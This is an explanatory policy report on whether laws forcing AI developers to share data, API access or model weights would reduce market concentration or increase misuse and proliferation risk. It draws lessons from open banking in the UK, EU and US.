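# Would mandated access to AI data and models reduce market concentration or raise safety risks?

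## What could AI companies be made to share?

An access mandate is a legal duty on a company to let others, often its competitors, use its data, service or technology on terms set by a regulator or court. Telephone companies have had to connect their rivals' calls. Banks in several countries have had to let customers share account data with other firms, an arrangement known as open banking. In 2025 and 2026, Google received orders to share part of its search data. Some researchers and campaigners now want similar duties for AI companies, hoping to reduce the dominance of the leading developers, the few companies whose models are the most capable at a given time. Critics fear that the same sharing would give more people access to dangerous abilities. Much depends on what companies would have to share, since "access to AI" can mean anything from one person's old chats to a complete model.

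### How a model comes to exist

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models.

To prepare training data, developers gather text, images and other material, much of it from the public web, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. They then begin pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power. During this stage, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples. The model contains a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. When a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science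 by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and reward it for answers that human raters or automatic checks identify as good. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. That tendency is therefore stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and someone who has the weights can train it away.

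Once trained, a model is a set of files full of numbers. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter it without having the training data or asking the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the files costs almost nothing.

### How companies sell it, and what they collect

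For that reason, most leading developers keep their best weights on servers they control and charge customers to use the models. A customer's software sends a request through an API, an interface to a service that runs on the developer's servers, and receives the model's answer. The customer pays by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At those rates, a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer costs 12 cents. The product page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 model that already has a successor, lists $10 and $50 for the same amounts.

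Since every request passes through the seller's systems, the seller can log it, refuse it or close the customer's account. The seller can also give different customers different levels of access. TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%* describes Fable 5.1 as a broadly available model with safeguards that block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science, and Mythos 5.1 as a companion model with fewer of those restrictions.

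Consumers mostly use these models through chatbots, which collect a lot of data. The June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* covers prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and data from other services that the user connects. It also covers which features people use, their feedback on answers, their device and their approximate location. Providers use this data to tailor the service to each user, for instance by remembering details from earlier conversations, and to train future models.

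Training on users' chats is now the norm. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The study relied on what the policies disclose, so it does not measure how much any company gains from the data. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 to allow such training unless the user opts out, according to Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot*. OpenAI's consumer policy does not apply to content that it processes for API customers, which separate agreements govern. A law that simply said "user data" would leave it unclear whether it covered a hospital's or a bank's API traffic.

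### Four things a law could open up

**A user's own data.** Data portability is a customer's right to have data about them moved to another provider, one customer at a time. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already grants this right in Europe. *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), an organisation that promotes such transfers, observes that companies around the world now offer downloads, but the direct transfers between services that Article 20 also requires remain rare.

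*Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes two ways to move from another chatbot to Google's Gemini. Users can paste a ready-made prompt into the old chatbot, which writes a summary of their preferences, and then paste that summary into Gemini. Or they can upload a ZIP file of their past chats. Google built these tools voluntarily, to win customers. At launch they were unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, the same places where OpenAI's policy lists portability as a statutory right.

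A right to export data does little for users if no other service can read the file. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls portability without compatible formats or affordable transfer "largely formal". In *AI & Data Portability*, the Data Transfer Initiative presents a common format it has written for conversation histories, covering messages, context and metadata. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) would go further and compel AI applications to open their "memory context" to other applications, citing open banking as a precedent. That would include the profile of a user inferred by the provider's software.

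**Bulk data sharing** requires a company to give competitors a dataset covering many users, without each user having to request it. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the search engines it regulates to share data on queries and clicks with competing search engines. An AI version might cover training text, chat logs, or people's ratings of answers.

In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) use the UK competition authority's distinction between training data, which builds a model's core abilities and comes mainly from public sources, and alignment data, which shapes its behaviour and tends to be proprietary, costly and hard to obtain. A mandate to share training text could therefore give competitors a lot of what they can already collect themselves. Meyers and Bourreau doubt that any general sharing rule would be well targeted, because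 it would miss some companies that hoard important data and would cover data that nobody needs. They make an exception for letting users transfer their chat history to a rival, preferably in formats that the industry agrees on. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators gave the study support or input, but the views are Meyers and Bourreau's own.

**Paid API access.** Leading developers already sell API access, so a duty to sell would matter mainly where they refuse a customer, raise the price or attach conditions. One such condition is a ban on using the model to develop a competing one. Meyers and Bourreau report that the French competition authority identified this as a risk. The ban is aimed at distillation, in which a buyer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. The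 *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples to fine-tune a highly capable model this way. Distillation still requires a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself put a firm ahead of the leaders.

**Weights.** Sharing the weights gives the recipient the model itself. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer usually keeps the training code and data. A competitor with the weights can run, adapt and sell the model, but may not know how to build the next one. Instead of requiring publication, a law could require developers to give the weights to a few vetted firms. Contracts could then bind those firms, though every extra copy would give thieves another target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting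 that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

| What the law opens | Does the recipient get a copy? | Can the owner see how the recipient uses it? | Can the owner withdraw access? | Rival model, or only products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own data | Yes, of one person's records | No | Only for future transfers | Mostly products; makes switching easier |
| Bulk datasets | Yes, of many people's records | No, unless audits reveal it | Only for future deliveries | A rival model, if the data is scarce |
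| Paid API access | No, only of the answers | Yes, request by request | Yes, but the buyer keeps past answers | Products; a rival model only through distillation |
| Weights | Yes, of the whole model | No, once the recipient runs it alone | No, once the weights are public | Both, but not the means to train a successor |

### Terms, and the difference that compulsion makes

A duty to give access means little without a rule about price, because an owner could comply by asking a billion dollars. Lawmakers therefore often require fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, which cover price and other conditions of access. "Non-discriminatory" means that similar customers get similar terms and, in a strict version, that the owner treats outsiders no worse than its own product teams. Disputes centre on "reasonable". If a regulator set the API price at the cost of running the model, customers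 would pay for electricity and chips but contribute nothing towards the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training. If it let the developer recover as much as it liked, the duty would achieve nothing. "Fair" usually concerns the other conditions, such as what a buyer may do with the model's answers.

None of this arises when a company opens a model by choice, as many do. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and earns money by hosting them for customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, then in April 2026 introduced Muse Spark, a model without downloadable weights. A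 company that releases voluntarily chooses which model to release and when, and it can decide not to release the next one. Such releases may therefore be poor evidence of what would happen if the law required companies to share the models they most want to keep closed.

A mandate also changes the choices the law leaves to the company, especially its prices. Xu and colleagues study this in a two-period mathematical model. A developer sets its fee and its degree of openness. A customer, such as the maker of a coding tool, builds a product on the developer's AI model and gets better at using it with practice. In the second period, a rival AI model arrives. If practice matters enough, the developer benefits from charging little at first, because an experienced customer will stay and pay later. But if the law requires full openness, published tools and information make the rival's model so much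 easier to adopt that the customer will leave anyway. The developer then has no reason to keep its early fee low, so it charges more from the start, and the customer may build less in the first period than it would have without the law.

Xu and colleagues call it an "openness trap" when that early loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. The trap is a theoretical possibility that has not been measured. Outside it, their mandate does not reduce overall welfare and may increase it, and the trap can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model. A regulator would want to know how much of that experience carries over before imposing a mandate.

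### Misuse and proliferation

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as when a criminal gets a model to write malicious code and uses that code to break into a company's network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations.

Proliferation is the spread of dangerous capabilities to more people, groups or states. Suppose a model that is very good at finding unknown software flaws runs only on its developer's servers, and then a government that could never have built such a model obtains the weights. The capability has proliferated at that point, even if the government attacks nobody for years. Distillation can have a similar but smaller effect, since it transfers some of a closed model's abilities to a model that the original developer does not control.

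The relevant measure in both cases is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. If an equally capable model is free to download, forcing a second company to publish its own adds little risk. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can greatly raise the total risk even if each adds an acceptable amount.

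### Two tests for a mandate

The first test of a mandate is whether it supplies what competitors need to enter the market. They may lack data, but they may equally lack computing power, skilled staff or customers, and access to chat logs would not give a firm the money to buy a hundred thousand chips. API access lets a firm sell products without training its own model, but leaves it dependent on the company it hoped to challenge.

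The second test is whether anyone can undo a harmful transfer. A developer can close an API account as soon as it detects abuse, but it cannot take back answers already sent. A regulator can stop the next delivery of a dataset and order the recipient to delete the previous one, but must then check that it did. Nobody can recall published model weights. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who saved the files can keep running the model and remove its safeguards.

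## Why is AI concentrated, and what could access rules change?

Chip designers sell to cloud companies, which rent computing power to model developers, which sell answers to application makers. Concentration is highest at the start of this chain and tends to fall towards the end, so an access rule that helps at one stage may do nothing at another.

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares in per cent. In an invented market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly would score 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader here contributes more than half of the index with 40 per cent of the market. Calculating the HHI requires deciding which products belong to the market and what to count, and in AI these choices make a big difference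 to the result.

### From chips to applications

Nvidia designs most of the chips on which developers train their models. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) puts its share at 80% to 92%. The 92% figure comes from a page about PC graphics cards, so the other estimate the paper cites, 80–90% of AI training chips in 2025, is safer to rely on. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software that most AI engineers use to program these chips. Switching to another company's chips means rewriting a lot of code, which makes it harder for AMD or Google to win customers even with good hardware.

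Cloud computing is less concentrated. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group data reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Amazon had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a combined 61%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* reported a combined share of 63% a year earlier, after two years of slow increase. Newcomers are growing fast from a low base. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, had 3%, while Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave had 2% each. These figures cover all cloud services because Synergy does not report AI separately.

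Estimates of market share in foundation models vary by source. Abbott and Marar's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* cites a December 2025 estimate that ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use, Google's Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. Barnett's *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites another tracker's US figures for the same month, which were about 75% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Copilot and almost 6% for Gemini. Copilot was built on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's technology had a larger share than ChatGPT alone. For tools that write code, however, Küsters and Kullas cite a mid-2025 estimate that put OpenAI at 21%, well behind Anthropic's Claude at 42%.

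Applications are the most crowded layer. Barnett lists four leading cloud providers in the US, compared with eleven image generators and eleven music generators. He acknowledges that a count of firms is only anecdotal evidence, since one firm in a group could have nearly all the customers. Küsters and Kullas have become more worried about this layer since their first assessment in March 2024. Microsoft has put Copilot into its Office software, Google has put Gemini into many of its products, and in October 2025 OpenAI began to let companies such as Booking.com and Spotify offer their services inside ChatGPT. A company that controls where people look for applications can favour some over others, as critics have long accused app store owners of doing.

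### Why large developers have an advantage

Vipra and Korinek (2023) gave an early and influential account of the economics in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Training a model costs a great deal up front, while serving each additional customer costs little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $500 million, the model stays useful for a year, and each customer costs $20 to serve. A developer with 5 million customers must charge each of them $120 to break even, while one with 100 million needs to charge only $25. An entrant with an equally good model therefore has to find a huge number of customers quickly or sell at a loss until it does.

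The same AI model can plan a holiday and find errors in a program, so its developer can spread the training cost over many markets. A second company that trains a similar model duplicates that cost. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, which means that one producer can serve it more cheaply than several.

Abbott and Marar object that AI developers have higher running costs than companies such as social networks, because they must keep testing and refining their models. But testing a model costs about the same whether it has one million users or a hundred million. This work is better seen as a recurring fixed cost, which also favours large firms. The cost of the chips and electricity needed to answer requests is a better reason to expect limits to the advantage of size, because it grows with use.

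The need for computing power raises the cost of entry further. Models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power, so a firm that wants to overtake the leaders usually has to spend more. Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024) describes a system that Meta was reportedly building with 350,000 Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost more than $10 billion. Money may not be enough, because large data centres draw more than 100 megawatts and companies that want to build them compete for grid connections as well as chips.

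Young developers have often solved this problem by making deals with the cloud giants, which also sell their own AI models. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, which agreed to use Microsoft's cloud. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which made Amazon its main cloud provider. Regulators worry that such deals make the challengers dependent on the incumbents. Barnett thinks they have mostly helped competition, because without Microsoft's money OpenAI might still be a little-known start-up. He also points out that the ties have loosened, since Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 and gave up its right of first refusal that October.

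Users' chats and ratings can add to a leading developer's advantage. If training on them improves the model, it attracts more users, who supply more data. A similar loop has helped Google refine its search results for years. Vipra and Korinek judged this effect relatively minor in AI compared with the economies of scale in training. A chatbot also doesn't become more useful just because a user's friends use it, as a social network does.

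Skilled staff are scarce as well. It takes years to learn how to build a leading model, so entrants often have to recruit from the leaders, and few people will move to a weaker company without a large pay rise. The biggest firms can afford to hire whole teams. In 2024 Google hired the founders and senior staff of the chatbot company Character.AI in a deal reportedly worth more than $2.5 billion. Still, researchers can leave and raise large sums, as former DeepMind and Meta researchers did when they founded Mistral, the leading French developer.

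Finally, a good model has to reach customers. Microsoft and Google can add an assistant to software that hundreds of millions of people already use. Meta went further in October 2025, when it barred competing AI providers from its WhatsApp business tools but kept its own assistant in the app. The European Commission opened an investigation that December.

Habit may also keep the market concentrated. Küsters and Kullas cite work by Nagle and Yue on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. It accounts for about 1% of the global market for running language models. Closed models received 80% of its traffic although they cost six times as much as open ones on average, and customers often chose them even when an open model was cheaper and scored better on tests. Nagle and Yue estimate the lost savings across the market at $24.8 billion for 2025. That figure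 probably overstates the effect of habit, because test scores leave out things that businesses pay for, such as reliability and support.

### How the 2023 forecast has held up

Vipra and Korinek expected a few firms to dominate the frontier, while developers of weaker models competed intensely. OpenAI was the clear leader at the time. Much of what happened next seems at first to contradict their prediction.

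According to a Stanford report that Küsters and Kullas cite, the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But this figure tracks a fixed level of ability, which was well behind the frontier by the end of the period. Vipra and Korinek's forecast implies that old capabilities become cheap, and better chips and software would have lowered the price to some extent even without competition.

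Korinek and Vipra themselves found in a follow-up study, cited by Abbott and Marar, that 17 developers had also surpassed the original version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, by November 2024. GPT-4 was by then about 20 months old, so most of the 17 had overtaken a former leader rather than the current one. Changes among the leading models are more telling. Claude became the favourite of programmers, and in December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 set new records on several reasoning tests. Küsters and Kullas, who described the model market as "winner-takes-most" in 2024, now see real competition between several leaders.

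The third surprise was the strength of open-weight models. On some tests, the gap between the best open and closed models shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that competed with much more expensive American ones. DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million to train R1's base model, but industry analysts whom Barnett cites put total development and infrastructure costs at around $500 million. DeepSeek had also drawn on open models from Meta and Alibaba, so its success is as much evidence of the value of other firms' weights to an entrant as of the cost of starting from nothing.

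Vipra and Korinek's forecast has been fairly accurate, but no natural monopoly has emerged. The market has several leaders, and their followers are closer behind than Vipra and Korinek expected. A concentration index such as the HHI could be high in such a market even while its firms compete fiercely.

Barnett takes the changes as evidence against "tipping", the idea that one company's lead will soon become permanent. He points out that Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones. Both quickly lost their lead, but to Apple and Google, so the example is more reassuring about the risk of a permanent leader than about the power of a few giants. Küsters and Kullas warn that the current competition is fragile because the cost of the next generation of models could drive some competitors out.

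### Is data a barrier to entry?

Many proposed access rules assume that data is a barrier to entry, but Abbott and Marar of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, disagree. Developers can collect text from the web, buy it or use free collections such as Common Crawl, which covers 50 billion pages. They can also generate synthetic data, artificial examples that imitate real ones. Having the right data often matters more than having a lot of it. For example, a face-recognition system for a large American city will work better if trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million of one sex or race. A large store of data also does not guarantee success, since Google had one and OpenAI still beat it to the most popular chatbot.

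Barnett makes a similar point in a chapter that Abbott and Marar quote. He takes the successful entry of Anthropic and Mistral in text, and of other start-ups in images and video, as a sign that data does not usually keep firms out. Yet his later 2026 article, which is mainly about partnerships, calls for stronger enforcement of copyright against AI developers. That would make training data more expensive, and the firms with the least money would find it hardest to pay.

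Part of the disagreement comes from how "barrier" is defined. Abbott and Marar count a cost of entry as a barrier only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than the proposed remedy would. By this definition, a lack of data could keep a company out of the market without being a barrier, because the remedy might do more harm. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on a judgement about regulation. Someone who only wants to know whether entrants lack data can accept most of their evidence without accepting that judgement.

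Competition authorities have been more worried. According to Abbott and Marar's summary, the US Federal Trade Commission expects that as fresh public data runs short, large technology companies will gain from the data their other services collect. Bruegel reported in 2024 that developers had already reached the limits of the available high-quality text. It also reported that the French competition authority wanted collective licensing so that developers would not have to negotiate with each rights holder. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was training its models on YouTube videos on unfair terms while blocking rival developers from training on them.

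Küsters and Kullas give examples of how much training data can cost. Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* $20–25 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with News Corp was reported to be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, or about $3,000 for each work. The leading developers can afford such sums, but many start-ups cannot. Küsters and Kullas still rate the overall concern about training data as "moderate", below chips and applications, because synthetic data and collective licences may offset some of the disadvantage.

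The two sides often discuss different data. Abbott and Marar are persuasive about public web text. Licensing books and newspapers is expensive, but forcing OpenAI or Anthropic to share its copies would not help much, because neither company can give away publishers' rights. YouTube is a better candidate for mandatory sharing because one company controls access, although other people own many of the videos.

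That leaves users' chats and ratings, which competitors cannot buy or collect from the web. Nobody in this dispute has measured how much they would help a rival. Their value may be changing because developers increasingly train models on designed tasks, such as programming problems, instead of more text. A mandate to share chats would rest on the assumption that this data would make a competitor's model noticeably better.

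### What an access rule could reach

Bruegel distinguishes data, which many companies can use at once, from chips, which cannot train one company's model while training another's. Sharing chips therefore means deciding who goes without, while a company that shares data or model weights keeps its own copy, even if it loses an advantage.

| Cause of concentration | Access that could relieve it | What would remain |
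|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model | Weights, or API access for firms that only build products | The cost of training the next model |
| Scarce chips and electricity | None of the four kinds | The whole problem |
| Data learned from users | Bulk data sharing | The skill and computing power needed to use it |
| A user's history with one chatbot | Data portability | Habit, brand and links to other software |
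| Content that one platform controls | Bulk data sharing by that platform | Rights that belong to other people |
| Scarce skilled staff | None of the four kinds | The whole problem |
| Control of distribution | None of the four kinds | Default positions in phones, search and office software |

European competition law can sometimes force the owner of an "essential facility", something rivals cannot do without, to let them use it. Bruegel argues that this doctrine does not fit AI hardware, because it has no single source. A regulator would also struggle to ration chips fairly. If it served buyers in order of arrival, the first could take the entire supply and resell it, and if it set quotas, it would have to decide how much each developer deserves. Compute therefore needs other remedies, such as public investment or merger controls.

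Distribution is different because an access rule could address it, but the rule would have to apply to the product that distributes the assistant, not the model. For example, requiring Meta to open WhatsApp to other assistants might let a rival's assistant into the app, but requiring Meta to publish a model would not.

API access could help thousands of firms that build applications but leave the market for models as concentrated as before. Vipra and Korinek defend something close to this outcome. They argue that if training costs limit the market to a few leading developers, governments may need to treat those developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. The rules would aim to stop them from favouring their own applications and so extending their power into the markets that depend on their models.

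## Did open banking increase competition, and who used it?

A bank can see its customers' wages, bills and overdrafts, but a rival lender can't, so the rival struggles to tell safe borrowers from risky ones. A new AI developer without users' chats has a similar problem. Open banking is one of the best-studied attempts to solve this kind of problem by law. It drew new firms and investment into finance, and a related British scheme helped some businesses borrow from lenders they had not used before. There is much less evidence that open banking made the big banks smaller.

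### How a customer's data reaches another firm

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to show her current account and her credit card on one screen. The app shows her which data it needs and why, and she agrees. It then sends her to her bank's own website, where she logs in as usual and confirms. The bank checks that a regulator has authorised the company behind the app and gives that company a digital key, which works only for the data she agreed to share. The company's software can use the key to request her balance and recent transactions through the bank's API. She repeats the process with her card provider.

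Banking Dive reported that under a 2024 US rule, a company could access a customer's data for at most a year before it had to ask the customer again. The customer could also withdraw permission at any time, and the company then had to delete the data it had collected.

Most schemes also let an app start payments. For example, a shop can ask a customer to approve a transfer straight from her bank account instead of paying by card.

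Budgeting apps existed before open banking. Customers gave them their bank passwords, and the apps logged in as the customer and copied the figures from the screen. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) describes this "screen scraping" as risky and unreliable, but it served much the same purpose as open banking. Open banking rules therefore made an existing practice safer, easier and harder for banks to block.

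### What different countries require

Babina and colleagues examined the rules of 168 countries. By October 2021, governments in 80 of them had taken at least some steps towards open banking, and 49 had adopted their main policies. Of the regulators that stated their aims, 97% mentioned innovation, 82% competition and 29% wider access to finance.

The UK was among the first countries to require open banking. In 2017 its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered nine large banks to open their customers' accounts to authorised firms from 2018. These firms pay nothing for the data. They include other banks and fintechs, the technology-based companies that compete with banks or build on their services.

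The EU made sharing compulsory through its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), but its regulators did not supply a technical standard. East Asian regulators have tended to specify how the technology should work, but usually let banks choose whether to take part. Without a common standard, a start-up may have to adapt its software to hundreds of banks instead of writing it once.

Australia and Brazil both require banks to share customer data. In Australia, only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023, according to Accenture's 2024 review of the scheme for the Australian Banking Association, which represents the banks that have to run it.

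Among the countries that had decided by 2021 whether banks must share data, 88% made sharing compulsory, but only 18% required the recipients to share data in return. Without that requirement, a recipient can take a bank's data and share none of its own, even if it is much bigger than the bank.

### How many people use it?

The UK has the most detailed figures. Joachim, a data scientist at Open Banking Limited, which runs the British scheme, reports 16.5 million "user connections" in December 2025, up from 12.1 million a year earlier. A connection links a customer to one bank brand, so someone who links accounts at three brands counts three times. Others have treated the figure as a number of people, including TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026), which describes the connections as "active users".

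The number of people who use open banking through these banks must be lower, though nobody has published how much lower. But the count covers only 20 brands belonging to the nine banks under the CMA's order, so it misses customers who connect accounts elsewhere. It also does not distinguish people who check a budgeting app every morning from those who have used open banking to pay one bill.

Payments show activity more directly. Customers made 351 million open banking payments in 2025, 57% more than in 2024. *UK Open Banking passes billion payments & 100bn API calls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the monthly total reached 40.16 million in June 2026. One of the fastest-growing uses is "sweeping", in which an app regularly moves money between a customer's own accounts, such as from a current account into savings. These transfers nearly doubled in number in 2025.

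Apps and other services made 24 billion successful requests to the banks' APIs in 2025, but this figure is a poor measure of how much people used open banking. There were roughly 14 million connections on average over the year, which works out to about 1,700 requests per connection, or between four and five a day. Few people look at their finances that often, so much of this traffic is probably software refreshing balances in the background.

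The most recent available count of people using open banking comes from a February 2020 consumer survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. Babina and colleagues analysed the answers of 4,310 people with an everyday bank account. Among those who knew whether they used services that rely on open banking, 8.6% used them for advice, such as budgeting or saving, and 5.5% used them for credit, such as applying for a loan or comparing offers. Few did both, so about 13% used at least one. Leaving out people who did not know may inflate that share, but Babina and colleagues suspect that the survey undercounts users because many customers do not realise that an app relies on open banking.

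People who worried about sharing their data were less likely to use either kind of service. People with jobs and people who had missed bill payments used both kinds more. Young people were more likely to use the advice services.

People can be very reluctant to share data even when a loan depends on it. In *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, Nam (2022) studied applicants to a German online lender. According to Babina and colleagues, the vast majority of those who let the lender see their credit report refused to also share their bank data.

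### Who should pay for the access?

In the UK, the nine banks pay for the software, security and staff that keep the APIs running, and the recipients get the data free. In the United States, a dispute over who should pay has helped to delay the whole scheme.

In 2010, Congress gave consumers a right to electronic copies of their financial data through section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish a detailed rule until October 2024. The rule generally barred banks from charging other firms for the data. The largest institutions had to comply by April 2026 and the smallest by April 2030, while banks with less than $850 million in assets were exempt.

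Banks sued, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its powers and that the rule made them build costly systems without letting them recover the cost. The Trump administration then called the rule unlawful and began to rewrite it in August 2025. According to Columbia Gorge News, the court has suspended enforcement, and the lawsuit is on hold until the new version is ready.

In 2025 JPMorgan Chase proposed fees for aggregators, companies that connect to many banks and pass the data on to apps. By October it had reached a deal with Plaid, one of the best-known aggregators, as Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025) reported. Banks said that fees let the market decide what the service is worth, but an app that needs data from JPMorgan's customers cannot get it from a cheaper bank.

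The CFPB sent its new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026 without publishing the text, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). One option would give data recipients a set number of free requests and let banks charge for the rest, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026). Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fees. Sixteen years after Congress created the right, there was still no enforceable federal rule on how banks must honour it.

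A charge per request would affect some recipients more than others. Suppose a bank charged a tenth of a cent per request. A lender that reads an applicant's account ten times would pay one cent, a negligible amount on a loan. A budgeting app that makes 1,700 requests a year, the British average per connection, would pay $1.70 a year for each connected account, which is a lot for an app that charges its users nothing. A fee could therefore leave open banking useful for lending but make free advice apps unprofitable, even if the regulator treated both the same way.

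### Did new firms enter?

Regulators mostly wanted open banking to bring in new competitors. To look for them, Babina and colleagues counted investments in fintechs by venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope of rapid growth. The data covered 21 countries from 2011 to 2021. They measured how investment in each country changed after the government adopted open banking, and compared this with the change in countries of the same region that had not yet adopted it. This removes any trend that affected the whole region, but it gives the right answer only if investment in these countries would have followed similar paths without the new rules.

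After countries adopted open banking, the number of fintech investments rose by about a third and the amount invested more than doubled. For a typical country in the sample, which had 19 deals a year worth $89 million, that meant roughly seven more deals and another $125 million a year.

Some other explanations for the rise in fintech investment fit the data poorly. Before open banking, fintech investment was not growing faster in the countries that adopted it than in other countries. Investment in start-ups outside finance did not rise similarly, so a general boom in innovation is an unlikely explanation. Investment grew in companies that offer loans and in several other kinds of fintech, but not in cryptocurrency and other digital asset companies, which have little use for bank data.

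The 21 countries still provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Eleven of them follow the same EU rules, and three (Canada, China and the United States) had not adopted a policy by 2021, so the result rests on about eight separate decisions to adopt. A few unusual cases could therefore affect it a lot. Babina and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis leaving out one country at a time, which helps but does not add independent cases.

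Investors also reacted as soon as governments passed the policies, often before customers could share their data. Their investments show that they expected fintechs to do well, but not that fintechs took business from banks. The sample includes only countries where venture capital was already well established, so the effect might be smaller in a poorer country without such investors.

More tentative evidence suggests that the rise in deals was larger in countries where people were comfortable letting fintechs see their data, and that compulsory sharing accounts for the increase. However, Babina and colleagues had too few countries to reliably separate the effect of compulsory sharing from that of voluntary schemes.

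### Did customers borrow from the new lenders?

The most convincing evidence comes from a narrower British policy, Commercial Credit Data Sharing. It began in the second half of 2017 and applied to nine large banks, a slightly different group from the nine under the CMA's order. If a business with annual sales below £25 million agreed, its bank had to share details of its current account, loan repayments and company credit cards with other UK lenders.

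That limit created something close to an experiment, because a company with sales of £24 million is similar to one with £26 million, but only the first could use the scheme. Babina and colleagues compared companies on either side of the limit, with sales between £10 million and £40 million, during the three years before the scheme and the three years after. They recorded whether each company borrowed from a lender it had not used in the previous three years.

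In an average year, 5.3% of the companies did so. The scheme raised that chance by 1.36 percentage points for companies that qualified, or about 14 more per thousand each year. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2025) put the increase at 1.53 points in a later version of the study.

The gain appeared only among customers of the nine banks that had to share data, which strengthens the case that the scheme caused it. The gain came mainly from non-bank lenders. Interest costs also fell for companies that found such a lender, which suggests that they got cheaper loans. But these companies may have been unusually good borrowers, so others might not get the same saving.

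Companies with no earlier loans gained nothing measurable, even though their bank accounts could have shown new lenders that they were reliable despite having no credit history. A bank that sees a healthy account will often have offered its owner a loan already, so opening the data helped other lenders find good customers who had already borrowed. The study provides little evidence about businesses as small as a corner shop, since even the smallest company in it sold £10 million a year.

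An established lender already has money and staff, so bank data may be the main thing it lacks, but few AI start-ups are in that position.

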